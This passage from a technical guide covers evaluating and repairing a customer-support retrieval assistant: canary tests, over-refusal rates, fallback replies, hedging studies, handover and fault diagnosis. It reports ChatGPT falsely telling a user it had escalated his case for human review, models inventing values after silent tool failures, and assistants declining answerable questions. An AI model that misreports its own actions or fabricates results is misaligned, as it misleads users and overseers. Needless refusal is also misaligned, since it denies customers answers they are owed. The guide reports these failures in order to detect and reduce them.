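| 4 | 80% | 0.862 | 0.793 | 0.767 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.757 | 0.588 | 0.645 |

Google's product has the highest accuracy because it answers nearly everything, but it falls to last place at the highest penalty. That fall depends on how canaries were scored. Google's product answered 53 of 54 canary trials, and 33 of those answers were true. If those 33 had counted as right, it would have stayed ahead of CustomGPT.ai's product even at *k* = 9, by about 0.70 to 0.66. Counting them as wrong makes sense for a company with private documents. Do Rosario and colleagues expect that a product will invent answers there if it never declines a question, but they didn't test this.

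The canary results rest on only 18 questions, which became canaries by accident when their source pages turned out not to state the answer. Asking each question three times added little information because the products nearly always behaved the same way each time. If CustomGPT.ai's 16.7% is treated as 3 questions out of 18, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 39%. The difference from Google's 98.1% is still much too large to be due to chance.

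The products also received different prompts. The researchers told OpenAI's and Google's products to rely on the documents and gave them a sentence to use when declining. CustomGPT.ai's product didn't receive this instruction because its platform doesn't accept one with each request. The researchers, who work for CustomGPT.ai, discovered this only afterwards. The difference probably didn't favour their product, which declined most often even without the instruction. But the test can't show how the products would behave under the same instructions.

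The appliance company could make better canaries by taking 100 real questions that its documents answer and, for each one, removing every passage with the answer from a copy of the index. The assistant should answer the question with the full index and decline it with the reduced one. If it answered 20 of the 100 canaries, its true error rate on such questions would plausibly be between 13% and 29%, which is precise enough to reveal a large change after an update. Asking each question with the full index also tests for the opposite mistake, declining a question the documents answer.

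### Refusing too often

An assistant can pass every canary test by refusing every question, so the company also has to measure over-refusal, the share of answerable questions that the assistant declines. The company can calculate this from the canary study's counts, because the documents contained the answers to the other 982 questions.

| Product | Canary trials answered | Answerable questions declined |
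|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | 98.1% | about 0.1% |
| OpenAI | 22.2% | about 2% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 16.7% | 9.8% |

The OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai products did about equally well on the canaries, but the CustomGPT.ai product declined about five times as many answerable questions. At CustomGPT.ai's rate, the appliance company's assistant would turn away nearly 1,000 customers a day whose answers were in its documents.

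Lowering the confidence threshold might not help those customers. Of CustomGPT.ai's 289 unnecessary refusals, 258 occurred when its search had returned no sources, so declining was reasonable and the fault was probably in the search. Only the other 31 could have been overcautious. The product was also overcautious in earlier trial runs, where a third of its failures were refusals or wrong answers even though the retrieved text contained the answer.

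Over-refusal by the model itself varies widely. Joren and colleagues found that models declined 1.6% to 11.1% of questions with sufficient context, and the small models that Chen and colleagues tested declined up to 29.7%. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstentions were mostly appropriate, so they focused on cases where models should have abstained but didn't.

That finding may not carry over to a support assistant, because unanswerable questions are far more common in benchmarks than in real traffic. As with detectors, precision falls when the cases to be caught are rare. If a model declines 60% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones, 92% of its refusals are appropriate when half of all questions are unanswerable, but only 39% are appropriate when 5% of questions are unanswerable.

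Some over-refusal is worth accepting. Suppose a good answer scores 1 point, a bad one loses *k*, and a withheld one loses *h*. Withholding a bad answer then gains *k* − *h* points compared with giving it, and withholding a good one loses 1 + *h*. With *k* = 4 and *h* = 0.5, the gain is 3.5 and the loss 1.5, so the company can withhold up to about 2.3 good answers for each bad one without lowering the total score. To check that it is within this limit, the company can have employees read a random sample of refusals each month along with the withheld drafts, provided the log keeps them. When the assistant declined before drafting an answer, employees can check instead whether the documents contained the answer and whether the search found it.

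## What the assistant says when it does not answer

An assistant that withholds an answer still has to reply, and some replies help the customer much more than others. The table gives seven possible replies to "can i still send it back if i opened it?"

| Fallback | Reply | When it fits | Cost to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second search | "One moment, I'm checking the rules for opened goods." | The documents probably contain the answer, but the search missed it | A few seconds |
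| Clarifying question | "Is the machine faulty, or have you changed your mind?" | The answer depends on something only the customer knows | One more message |
| Partial answer | "I couldn't find how long you have to return an opened machine. I can see that yours arrived on November 24." | The evidence supports some claims but not others | Still needs the deadline |
| Quoted passages | "One returns page says '28 days' for opened goods and another says '14 days'. I can't tell which is current." | The sources conflict | Has to interpret the sources |
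| Hedged answer | "I'm not sure, but it seems you have 14 days. Please check the returns page." | The evidence points to one answer but is weak | Has to check, and may lose the refund otherwise |
| Handover | "I can't confirm this, so I've sent your question to our returns team. They'll email you on Monday." | A mistake would be expensive, or the case needs a decision | A wait |
| Plain "I don't know" | "I don't know." | Nothing better is available | No answer and no next step |

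The assistant should usually search again before declining to answer, because a second search takes so little effort. In the trace shown earlier, the clause on opened goods ranked ninth of 20 results, so a narrower query might have moved it into the top four. If the second search also fails, the best reply depends on the cause of the doubt, which the checks described earlier can often identify.

A program can build the partial answer from the entailment scores. In the three-claim answer checked earlier, it would keep the delivery date (0.98) and the refund method (0.96) and remove the 30-day period (0.04). The reply should first state what is missing, because a customer who reads that the refund will go to their card may assume the company will accept the return.

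### Refusals and how people take them

People can prefer a false answer to no answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 US adults 18 general questions each, with a mix of correct answers, deliberately false answers and, for most participants, refusals. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, but were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals.

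People rated a bare "I'm unable to answer that question" about 1.2 on average on a scale from 1 to 5. When the system refused only 2 of the 18 questions, adding a reason, such as "as I found conflicting information", raised the average to 1.91. When it refused 4, a reason raised the average only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Refusals didn't lower people's ratings of the system as a whole, but they didn't make its other answers seem more accurate either.

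The participants had nothing to lose by believing a false answer. A customer who is told the wrong return deadline may also be satisfied until the shop refuses the parcel. A company that chose its fallback responses by satisfaction ratings would therefore reward guessing, much as ordinary benchmarks do.

Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from AVA*, studied refusals in real use. AVA uses World Bank reports to answer policy researchers' questions. When it lacks evidence, it replies "I don't know", gives a brief reason and suggests other ways to ask. Most of the 20 users interviewed welcomed this, and some treated a refusal as a sign of a gap in the research. A customer who needs a returns deadline wouldn't get that benefit. One user said they would go to Google after repeated refusals, and another thought "I don't know" sounded rude and wanted AVA to ask "do you mean?" instead.

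About 73% of AVA's users had only one session with it. The study didn't compare AVA with a version that refused less often, so it can't show whether refusals were the reason. Adding documents reduced AVA's refusals from between 40% and 70% of questions, when it had about 50 reports, to fewer than 10%, when it had more than 4,000.

### Hedges and disclaimers

The assistant can hedge by giving a doubtful answer with a warning instead of withholding it. This can save many good answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model has to discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

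The warning is informative only if it appears on some answers and not others. If the assistant added a warning to only the 800 flagged answers in the audit example, 40% of the answers with a warning would be unsupported, compared with 0.9% of the rest. If it added "AI can make mistakes" to all 10,000, 4% of the answers with a warning would be unsupported, which is the assistant's overall rate, so the warning would not help the customer judge any particular answer.

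*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions, and everyone could also search the web. In two groups, half the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

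| | No AI | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | n/a | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference compared with no hedges. They made people more accurate but less willing to use the system.

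Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate that an answer was more likely to be wrong. The hedges probably helped because the AI was wrong so often that almost any extra caution was useful. With an assistant that is right 96% of the time, random hedges would mostly make customers doubt correct answers.

A hedge on a wrong answer gives limited protection. In an exploratory analysis of the first-person group, people answered correctly 43.6% of the time when the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, and 52.0% when it was wrong and hedged. People without the AI got 64.7% of the same questions right. By these figures, a hedge prevents only about 15% of the harm from a wrong answer. In the earlier example with a 70% threshold for answering, hedging would lower the threshold only to about 66%. The company therefore shouldn't use hedges to justify giving answers it would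 otherwise withhold. A hedge about a shop's policy should also link to the relevant page, because customers can't verify the policy anywhere else.

### Choosing the words

Without such cues, readers are poor judges of when a model is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 participants across several experiments to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was correct. The three models used are all now old. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, but the readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made readers more confident without improving their judgements.

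The researchers then had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever their internal confidence. When the researchers analysed only the cases where the wording matched that confidence, the participants' estimates were closer to the truth. This analysis simulated a system that always matches its wording to its confidence, but no participant used one. Matching didn't improve the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions.

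Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's", although the last two phrases mean almost the same. Kim and colleagues found a much weaker effect, with 73.4% agreement even on answers with a first-person hedge. But their participants had to choose yes or no, so they would often have agreed by chance, and each answer came with an explanation and links. The appliance company could limit its assistant to two or three hedging phrases, tie each one to a measured range of accuracy, and test how customers understand them.

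A percentage isn't necessarily clearer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence scores. Some took a score as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, and one thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer. In an experiment with 5,151 US adults, people rated answers marked high-confidence only slightly more accurate than those marked low-confidence (3.77 and 3.62 out of 5). After learning whether the answer was right, people who had seen a high-confidence mark lost more trust on average.

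*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking single tokens as uncertain made people agree with the AI more often, without making them better at detecting errors. Perhaps people assumed the unmarked words had passed a check.

Quoting a source avoids some of these problems, because the customer can read the evidence instead of interpreting a score. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred excerpts to bare links because they showed what the answer was based on and took less effort to check. For the conflicting returns pages, the assistant should quote both periods with their dates, if it has them. It can also point out that returning the machine within 14 days satisfies both rules.

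### Clarifying questions

A clarifying question can resolve an ambiguous request, but it can't make up for a policy the assistant failed to find. If the assistant never found the clause on opened goods, asking for the model of the coffee machine only delays the refusal. Before asking, the assistant should check that different replies would lead to different answers, since a needless question wastes the customer's time.

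A good question can also make people less careful with the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a smart lock. Half answered two questions about their preferences before seeing a recommendation. Two of every three recommendations broke a requirement stated in the task, for example by proposing a two-week installation when the limit was one week.

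| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Part of the difference may have arisen because the recommendations fitted the preferences of the people who had answered questions. But these people accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the fault was in a part of the task they had been asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering questions makes people feel understood. After explaining that the machine works fine, the appliance company's customer may be more likely to believe the answer "30 days". The assistant should therefore check the final answer against the documents again and not treat the customer's reply as evidence about the policy.

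### Handing over to a person

A handover needs a rule that triggers it, a record to pass on and someone to receive it. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which the model can propose a handover, but fixed rules determine whether it happens. The system counts clarifying questions and requests for a person across the conversation, and resets the counts when the subject changes. The appliance company could use a similar rule to hand over the conversation after two failed searches or a repeated request for a person.

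The assistant can't hand every doubtful answer to an employee. At five minutes each, the 800 answers flagged each day would take about 67 hours of staff time. It makes more sense to reserve handovers for questions where a mistake could cost the customer money, or where an employee has authority the assistant lacks, such as permission to accept a late return.

Products differ in what they pass to the employee who takes over a conversation. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history and relevant variables, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the full email thread. The documentation for these products doesn't describe any test of whether the employee understood the case. A summary saves reading time but can contain unsupported claims, so the assistant should send the original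 conversation with it.

For the coffee machine, the returns team needs the customer's question, the order, the delivery date, the searches that failed and anything the assistant has already promised. It also needs to know when the customer first asked. Suppose the customer asked on Saturday, December 5, and the team is closed until Monday. The return period ends on Tuesday, December 8, so a correct answer emailed on Wednesday would be too late.

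The assistant should check the team's opening hours before it offers a handover. If nobody is available, it can create a ticket, give a realistic reply time and tell the customer how to keep their right to return the item while they wait. The retrieved page says to submit the returns form before the return period ends, so the assistant can safely suggest submitting it today.

### A handover that never happened

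For weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged a user named Allan Brooks in the delusion that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes the replies, which Adler read with Brooks's permission. ChatGPT wrote that it would "escalate this conversation internally". When Brooks asked for an update a few hours later, it claimed to have submitted several critical flags and marked the conversation for human review.

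None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not trigger a human review and could not see whether automatic systems had flagged the conversation. The false replies could have kept Brooks from reporting the problem himself, because he had reason to think that OpenAI already knew.

*SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into automatic checks, sensibly defines escalation in a customer-service reply as a live transfer, a ticket for a human specialist or a statement that a person will contact the customer. A phone number or a general support link doesn't count. ChatGPT's promise of a human review would probably meet this definition, so a company also needs to compare such promises with the tool log, as described earlier.

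It is safer for the software to create the ticket before the assistant mentions it. If the ticketing system returns a number, ordinary code can insert a fixed sentence with that number and the expected reply time. If the call fails, the assistant should say it couldn't pass the question on and give the customer a contact address. An assistant without a ticketing tool should never offer to escalate. Adler recommends giving chatbots an up-to-date list of their features and regularly testing whether they describe their abilities honestly. The appliance company could switch off the ticketing tool in a test system, ask for a manager in fifty different ways and count the false promises.

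Even when a ticket is real, the outcome depends on the person who receives it. Brooks eventually wrote to OpenAI's support team himself and described severe psychological harm. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and the information it remembered about him. When he objected, he got a generic message about hallucinations. To find such failures, the company should follow a sample of its handovers until the customer has an answer, and should not count a case as resolved just because the ticket has reached the queue.

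## Finding which component caused a bad answer

Suppose the appliance company learns that its assistant wrongly gave a customer 30 days to return an opened coffee machine. The answer alone doesn't show what to repair. The returns pages may have no clause on opened goods, the search may have missed the clause, or the model may have received it but did not apply it. A badly worded instruction or a failed order lookup can also lead to a wrong deadline. Depending on the cause, the repair might fall to whoever writes the returns pages, the engineer who runs the search, or someone else.

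A low quality score doesn't identify the cause either. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns each bad answer to the team that can repair it. AskALCF answers questions from users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and one part of it analyses the logs of those answers.

### Two questions about the evidence

The analysis depends mainly on two yes-or-no questions:

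- *R*: Were the retrieved passages sufficient to answer the question?
- *C*: Does the necessary information exist anywhere in the document collection?

*R* is Joren and colleagues' sufficiency test, and *C* applies the same test to the whole collection. For the complaint about the coffee machine, the two tests could give three different results.

**Missing document.** None of the four chunks in the log gives a return period for opened goods, so *R* is no. The program then searches the whole collection with other wordings, such as "unsealed" or "used", and finds only pages about postage and forms, so *C* is also no. Tuning the search would not help, so someone has to write the clause.

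**Failed search.** The four chunks are the same, so *R* is again no, but the wider search finds the clause in returns-07, so *C* is yes. The company should repair the search or the reranker. Writing a new page instead would leave it with two copies of the rule to keep up to date.

**Failed generation.** The four chunks include returns-07, which allows 14 days, but the model wrote "30 days". *R* is yes, so the fault arose after the search. Changing the search settings may still be the best repair. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that retrieving more passages was more likely to include the right one, but that answers got worse beyond a moderate number of passages.

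The program answers both questions without access to the assistant's reply, because a bad reply could make good passages look insufficient. For a complex question, it first lists the facts that an answer needs and marks the essential ones, then searches the collection for each essential fact. It marks them before the search so that it can't label a fact unimportant just because the fact is missing.

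If *C* is no, the wider search found nothing, but the document may still exist. Jiang and colleagues also found that 76% of the facts missing from the retrieved text were already in the collection. So at Argonne, facts are usually missing because the search failed to retrieve them, and writing more pages would seldom help.

The test doesn't handle outdated documents well. Last year's 28-day policy counts as sufficient context, so an answer that copies it can be classed as healthy. If the current policy is also in the collection, AskALCF may detect that the wider evidence doesn't support the answer. But when an answer is faithful to its context and still wrong, its rules attribute the error to the model, although the cause here is an old page that nobody removed.

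### Prompt faults, tool faults and the order of the checks

AskALCF applies 28 rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that matches determines the cause. The table groups the rules into five steps, with examples from the appliance company.

| Step | What the rules check | Cause if the check finds a fault | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tools and services | Tool | The order lookup timed out, and the model guessed the delivery date |
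| 2 | Explicit policies on scope and clarifying questions | Prompt | The assistant didn't ask which country the customer lives in, although the rules differ |
| 3 | *R* and *C* | Missing document or failed search | The clause doesn't exist, or the search missed it |
| 4 | Faithfulness and correctness of the answer | Model | The model received "14 days" and wrote "30 days" |
| 5 | Anything left over | Unknown | A person has to look at the case |

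The check for tool faults comes first because an outage can look like another kind of fault. If the search service is down, the assistant receives no passages, so the answer to *R* is no and the answer to *C* is yes. A program that started with those two questions would send an engineer to adjust the search ranking, even though the search never ran.

The check on answer quality comes late for a similar reason. When the passages lack the necessary clause, the answer usually scores badly too, so a program that checked the score first would attribute most failed searches to the model. AskALCF never uses a low score to diagnose a prompt fault, because the cause could be either a bad instruction or the model's failure to follow a good one.

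An answer counts as healthy only if the program has evidence that the context was sufficient and the reply was faithful and correct. If the evidence is missing, the result is "unknown".

The tool check works only if a failed tool leaves some sign of failure. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a tool that returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then reports as "the records". Agents often miss such failures. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted faults in the tools of six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error but only 58.8% with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without a planted fault, so the 58.8% figure overstates how many wrong values they noticed.

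Silent failures also lead to more invented answers. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini 2.5 Flash model call a tool that never returned a usable value. They counted a response as dishonest if the model stated a value anyway or gave a false reason for not having one. No responses were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% were when it reported success and returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value. The tool check would therefore miss the failures that most often mislead customers, and the later rules would probably identify the model as the cause.

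The company can make these failures visible. Sethi and colleagues added a one-sentence instruction to the prompt for the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" for the retrieval before answering. A simple program can read this flag in the log. Across all types of tool failure, dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Ordinary code can also test tool results, such as by rejecting an order record with a delivery date in the future. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), changing one filter name in the documentation of nine real services led agents to give wrong answers 89.8% of the time. Automatic checks on the results reduced this to 21.3%, mostly by making the agents abstain.

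### How accurate the diagnoses are

Jiang and colleagues ran their analysis on 2,174 AskALCF answers, then improved the analysis and ran it again on the same answers. The share without a diagnosis fell from 41.4% (900 answers) to 14.2% (309). Most of the improvement came from repairing one input, *R*. In the earlier run, 729 answers had no result for *R*, and 684 of these ended up as "unknown". With a revised test, only 106 remained without a diagnosis. The most common results for the others were a healthy answer (198), a missing document (150) and a failed search (147).

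To check the program's diagnoses, three scientists labelled 150 answers, and a fourth settled disagreements. After the researchers' changes, the program matched these labels on 123 answers, up from 108. The researchers had used 98 of the answers to guide those changes, so the other 52 are a fairer test. On those, matches rose from 35 to 40, or from 67% to 77%. With so few answers, the final figure could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 86%, and about two thirds of the 150 labels came from a single expert. A company using such a program could expect roughly one diagnosis in four to be wrong.

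The improved program found a fault in 1,295 of the 2,174 answers, or about 60%. This is not a reliable estimate of how often AskALCF fails, because the researchers measured the program's accuracy only on the labelled answers, which they had not drawn uniformly from the traffic.

Diagnoses can also change when nothing important has changed. The program uses a language model to reword each question for the wider search. In two otherwise identical runs, the rewordings differed for all 78 questions tested, and this changed the diagnosis for 16% of answers. Jiang and colleagues now save and reuse the rewordings, which makes the results repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. Editing a prompt without changing its meaning also changed 9 of 171 diagnoses in one run and 11 in another.

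### When a judge model may overrule the rules

After the rules choose a cause, a judge model reviews the decision. It can search the collection and read individual chunks, so it may find evidence that the earlier steps missed. It disagreed with the rules on 354 of 2,169 answers (16.3%).

Across the 98 training answers, only the judge was right in ten cases and only the rules were right in seven, so neither was reliable enough to settle every disagreement. The judge was most useful when the rules had relied on missing or weak evidence, because it could look for more. It was less reliable when the rules had relied on positive evidence that it couldn't improve on. Jiang and colleagues therefore let the judge overrule only seven types of rule, whose evidence it can check. In all other cases, the program keeps the original diagnosis and records the disagreement for a human reviewer.

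They also tried letting the judge override the rules whenever its confidence was at least 80%. The table compares the policies on an earlier version of the data.

| Policy | Agreement, 99 training answers | Agreement, 45 held-out answers | Answers wrongly blamed on missing documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 73% | 64% | 5 |
| Judge always overrules | 80% | 71% | 1 |
| Judge overrules if at least 80% confident | 77% | 67% | 2 |
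| Judge overrules seven types of rule | 81% | 71% | 5 |

The confidence threshold helped less because the judge's confidence reflected the kind and amount of evidence it had rather than how likely it was to be right. The judge's confidence was often highest when it already agreed with the rules, so the threshold was little help in choosing between them when they disagreed.

The evidence for the chosen policy is weak, though. On the held-out answers, the difference between 71% and 67% is only two answers. Letting the judge always overrule was about as accurate and sent fewer false requests to the people who write documents. Jiang and colleagues chose the restricted policy because people can inspect its seven conditions and the rules limit the damage if the judge gets worse.

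### Finding the faulty stage from logs alone

AskALCF has to search the document collection to answer *C*. RAGLog, a program by Naveed and colleagues, needs only the logs of calls to outside services such as search and language models, with no reference answers or changes to the assistant's code. Without the collection, it can't tell a missing document from a failed search, so it reports both as retriever faults. But it separates retriever faults from reranker faults, which AskALCF's main categories combine.

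RAGLog uses three kinds of checks. Simple rules detect names, numbers and dates that the rewriter dropped or added. A small embedding model measures similarity, for example to check whether the chunk closest to the question ranked near the top. A small language model performs five checks that require understanding the text.

One of these five, the evidence-flow check, follows each piece of necessary information from the search to the answer. For the coffee machine, the missing piece is the 14-day period:

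| Where the 14-day period appears | Likely faulty stage |
|---|---|
| In none of the retrieved chunks | Retriever |
| Only in chunks that the reranker excluded | Reranker |
| In the chunks passed to the model, but the answer omits or changes it | Generator |

This was the only single check whose removal significantly reduced accuracy on both of the researchers' test sets.

Three statistical models then use the results of all the checks to estimate the probability that each stage is faulty. RAGLog combines their estimates with fixed weights:

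*p* = ⅓ *p*(logistic regression) + ½ *p*(boosted trees) + ⅙ *p*(randomised trees)

If the three estimates for the reranker are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the result is 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.80. RAGLog flags the reranker if this result reaches a threshold, which the researchers set separately for each stage using labelled runs.

Naveed and colleagues tested RAGLog on the 1,500 runs mentioned earlier, 300 from each of the five open-source assistants. They compared it with two general-purpose coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which received the same logs and written definitions of each fault. The table shows how well each system identified individual faulty stages.

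| | RAGLog | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Cost of checking 10,000 answers | about $49 | about $108 | about $365 |

The agents were more often right when they flagged a stage, but they missed more than half of the faulty stages. RAGLog and Claude Code both used Claude Haiku 5.5, so RAGLog's advantage probably came from its fixed set of checks. RAGLog took about five seconds per answer, fast enough to check every answer after delivery.

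RAGLog's false alarms could still be a burden. It flagged at least one stage in 84% of the runs with a fault, but also in 13.6% of the runs without one. In the test, 37% of runs had a fault. If only 10% of the appliance company's 10,000 daily answers had one, RAGLog would flag about 840 faulty answers and about 1,220 good ones each day, so nearly 60% of its flags would be wrong. The company could raise the thresholds or use RAGLog only on answers that a detector has already flagged or a customer has questioned.

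The accuracy figures have other limits. Language models with access to the reference answers labelled the stages, and nobody checked the test labels independently by hand. On assistants that RAGLog hadn't seen in training, its F1 fell to 0.67, still higher than either agent's. Naveed and colleagues haven't tested RAGLog in live use. When they planted faults in 480 runs, the three systems performed almost equally well, with F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.84. Planted faults, such as a query cut in half, may be easier to spot in a log than natural ones.

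### Faults behind correct answers

Of the 1,500 runs, 551 had at least one faulty stage, and 202 of those still ended in a correct answer. As in the earlier GDPR example, a model can answer from its training when the search fails. A company that investigated only wrong answers would have missed more than a third of the faulty runs.

RAGLog correctly identified a faulty stage in 71% of these 202 runs, compared with 29% for Claude Code and 16% for Codex. When the final answer was wrong, the rates rose to 85% for RAGLog, 63% for Claude Code and 58% for Codex. Naveed and colleagues suggest that Claude Code and Codex may look for faults mainly when the answer seems bad.

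Some hidden faults are more urgent than others. When the researchers removed the chunks with the evidence from the search results, 49 of the 50 confirmed faults led to a wrong answer. When they misspelled the most important name in the text used for the search, only 3 of 74 did, because the search usually found the right chunks anyway. The appliance company should therefore start by investigating correct answers for which the search found no evidence.

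### When an agent searches several times

RAGLog doesn't support agents. When an agent searches several times, an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Suppose an agent first looks up the customer's coffee machine and confuses it with a model sold to cafés. Its next search correctly finds the returns policy for business customers, and it tells the customer that opened machines can't be returned. The error began with the product lookup, but the policy search looks at fault because it returned the wrong policy for this customer.

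Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, measured how hard it is to find the source of such errors. They planted a fault in an agent's first, second or third search and let it continue. The agent still reached the right answer more than 80% of the time, often because a later search made up for the fault. They tested two main methods of diagnosis on the failures where the fault was in the second or third search. In one, a judge model read the whole trace. The other repeated one search at a time with clean documents to see whether the answer became correct.

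These methods identified the faulty search in only 25% to 48% of cases, even though both had the reference answer, which a company usually lacks. The percentages are rough because the test included only 57 such failures. Still, a program that names a single faulty search in an agent's trace will often be wrong, so listing several candidates for a person to check would be more useful.

### A truncated context that looked like a weak model

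Some faults don't belong to any of these stages. In *RAGAL*, Mușetoiu (2026) describes an assistant he built for the technical-support staff of AFIR, the Romanian agency that manages European Union funds for rural development. The agency's data can't leave its computers, so RAGAL uses small open models on local hardware.

The assistant sometimes introduced itself against its instructions, ignored other rules, and repeated material from low-ranked documents. Once it answered in the wrong language. The cause was a missing setting, although Mușetoiu blamed the limits of a small model. His software didn't set how much text the model server, Ollama, should accept, so the server used its default of about 4,000 tokens. Ollama's documentation page *Context length* lists this default for machines with less than 24 gigabytes of video memory.

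When a prompt was too long, the server cut off the beginning without reporting an error. RAGAL's prompts started with about 2,000 tokens of rules, followed by the retrieved passages in order of rank. With ten 500-token passages, the server would remove the first 3,000 tokens, which contain all the rules and the two highest-ranked passages. After Mușetoiu set the limit explicitly, the symptoms disappeared.

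The two-question test would probably have misdiagnosed this problem. If the log contains the passages the search returned, *R* is yes, and a wrong answer appears to be the model's fault. Even a log of the exact text sent to the server wouldn't show that the text was cut, because the server shortened it after receiving it. To detect the shortening, the appliance company could compare the number of tokens it sent with the number the server reports having processed, or put a code word at the start of its longest prompts and ask the model to repeat it.

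RAGAL's 21 test questions had not exposed the fault. Mușetoiu found it only when he ran two real support cases through the assistant, which also revealed two more faults. In one case, the search had ranked a nearly identical old ticket among the top two results, but a rule that favoured manuals then moved eight other chunks above it. In the other, no suitable database script existed, so the model adapted one written for a different operation and invented a table name. All three faults could have been mistaken for a weakness in the model, but the model invented something only in the last.

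A later fault also looked like a model failure. The server software had turned on step-by-step reasoning without notice, and on hard questions the model reached its token limit before it wrote any answer. The user received an empty reply and no error message. Logging why the model stopped should make this fault easy to diagnose, because the log would show that the model had reached its limit.

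## Using feedback to correct documents, retrieval and prompts

Real cases can expose faults that test questions miss, as they did for Mușetoiu. A company with live traffic gets thousands of cases a day and must find the ones that went wrong. Customers sometimes point them out by rating an answer or reporting an error. More often they give indirect signs, such as asking again, leaving the chat or opening a support ticket. None of these signals directly measures whether the evidence supported the answer.

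| Signal | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Whether the customer liked the answer | A correct "no refund" can get a thumbs-down, and a false "30 days" a thumbs-up |
| Written report | What the customer believes is wrong | Reports are rare, and the customer may be mistaken |
| Rephrased question | Whether the customer wanted something else | The customer may be adding a detail, not correcting an error |
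| Abandonment | When the conversation ended | Satisfied customers leave too |
| Support ticket | Whether the customer still needed help | It may arrive weeks later with no link to the answer |

### Errors that customers don't report

Suppose again that 400 of the appliance company's 10,000 daily answers are unsupported, and that customers notice the problem in 60 of them. If a tenth of those customers click thumbs-down, the company gets 6 negative ratings. Another 480 customers get a supported answer they dislike, such as a correct refusal of a refund, and a twentieth of them click thumbs-down, adding 24 more. Of the 30 negative ratings, 24 are for supported answers, and the other 6 cover only 1.5% of the 400 unsupported answers.

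The reported errors are also unrepresentative. A customer notices immediately if the assistant describes the wrong machine, but not if it gives the wrong returns period. Suppose a new model makes as many errors but words them more convincingly, so that customers notice 30 instead of 60. Negative ratings will fall from 30 to 27, although the answers are no better. Liang and colleagues call the confident wrong answer that nobody checks a known blind spot, and recommend that companies disclose this limitation when they publish their figures.

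Unlike ratings, behaviour is available for every conversation, but its meaning depends on the product. In Adobe Express, the reformulation rate in August 2026 was 44.4% in the assistant's chat window and 33.1% on the ordinary search page for templates. On the search page, a new query usually means that the results weren't useful, while in chat it mostly means that the user has seen a design and wants to change it, perhaps with a bolder font. Most chat prompts don't trigger a search, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that search works worse in chat. Liang and colleagues would therefore count a new request as a search failure only if the assistant had just searched and the user was still looking for the same thing.

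A support assistant similarly needs to distinguish corrections from follow-up questions. The first answer probably missed the point if the customer replies "no, I mean the coffee machine, not the grinder", but it may have been fine if the customer asks "and who pays for postage?"

Abandonment is just as ambiguous. Adobe's chat had an abandonment rate of 59.5%, but this counts people who exported their design in what the logs treated as a new session. The definition of success matters even more. The share of chat use that led to a "meaningful action" was 7.6% or 40.5%, depending on which actions counted. When there is no sign of success or failure, Liang and colleagues recommend recording the outcome as unobserved.

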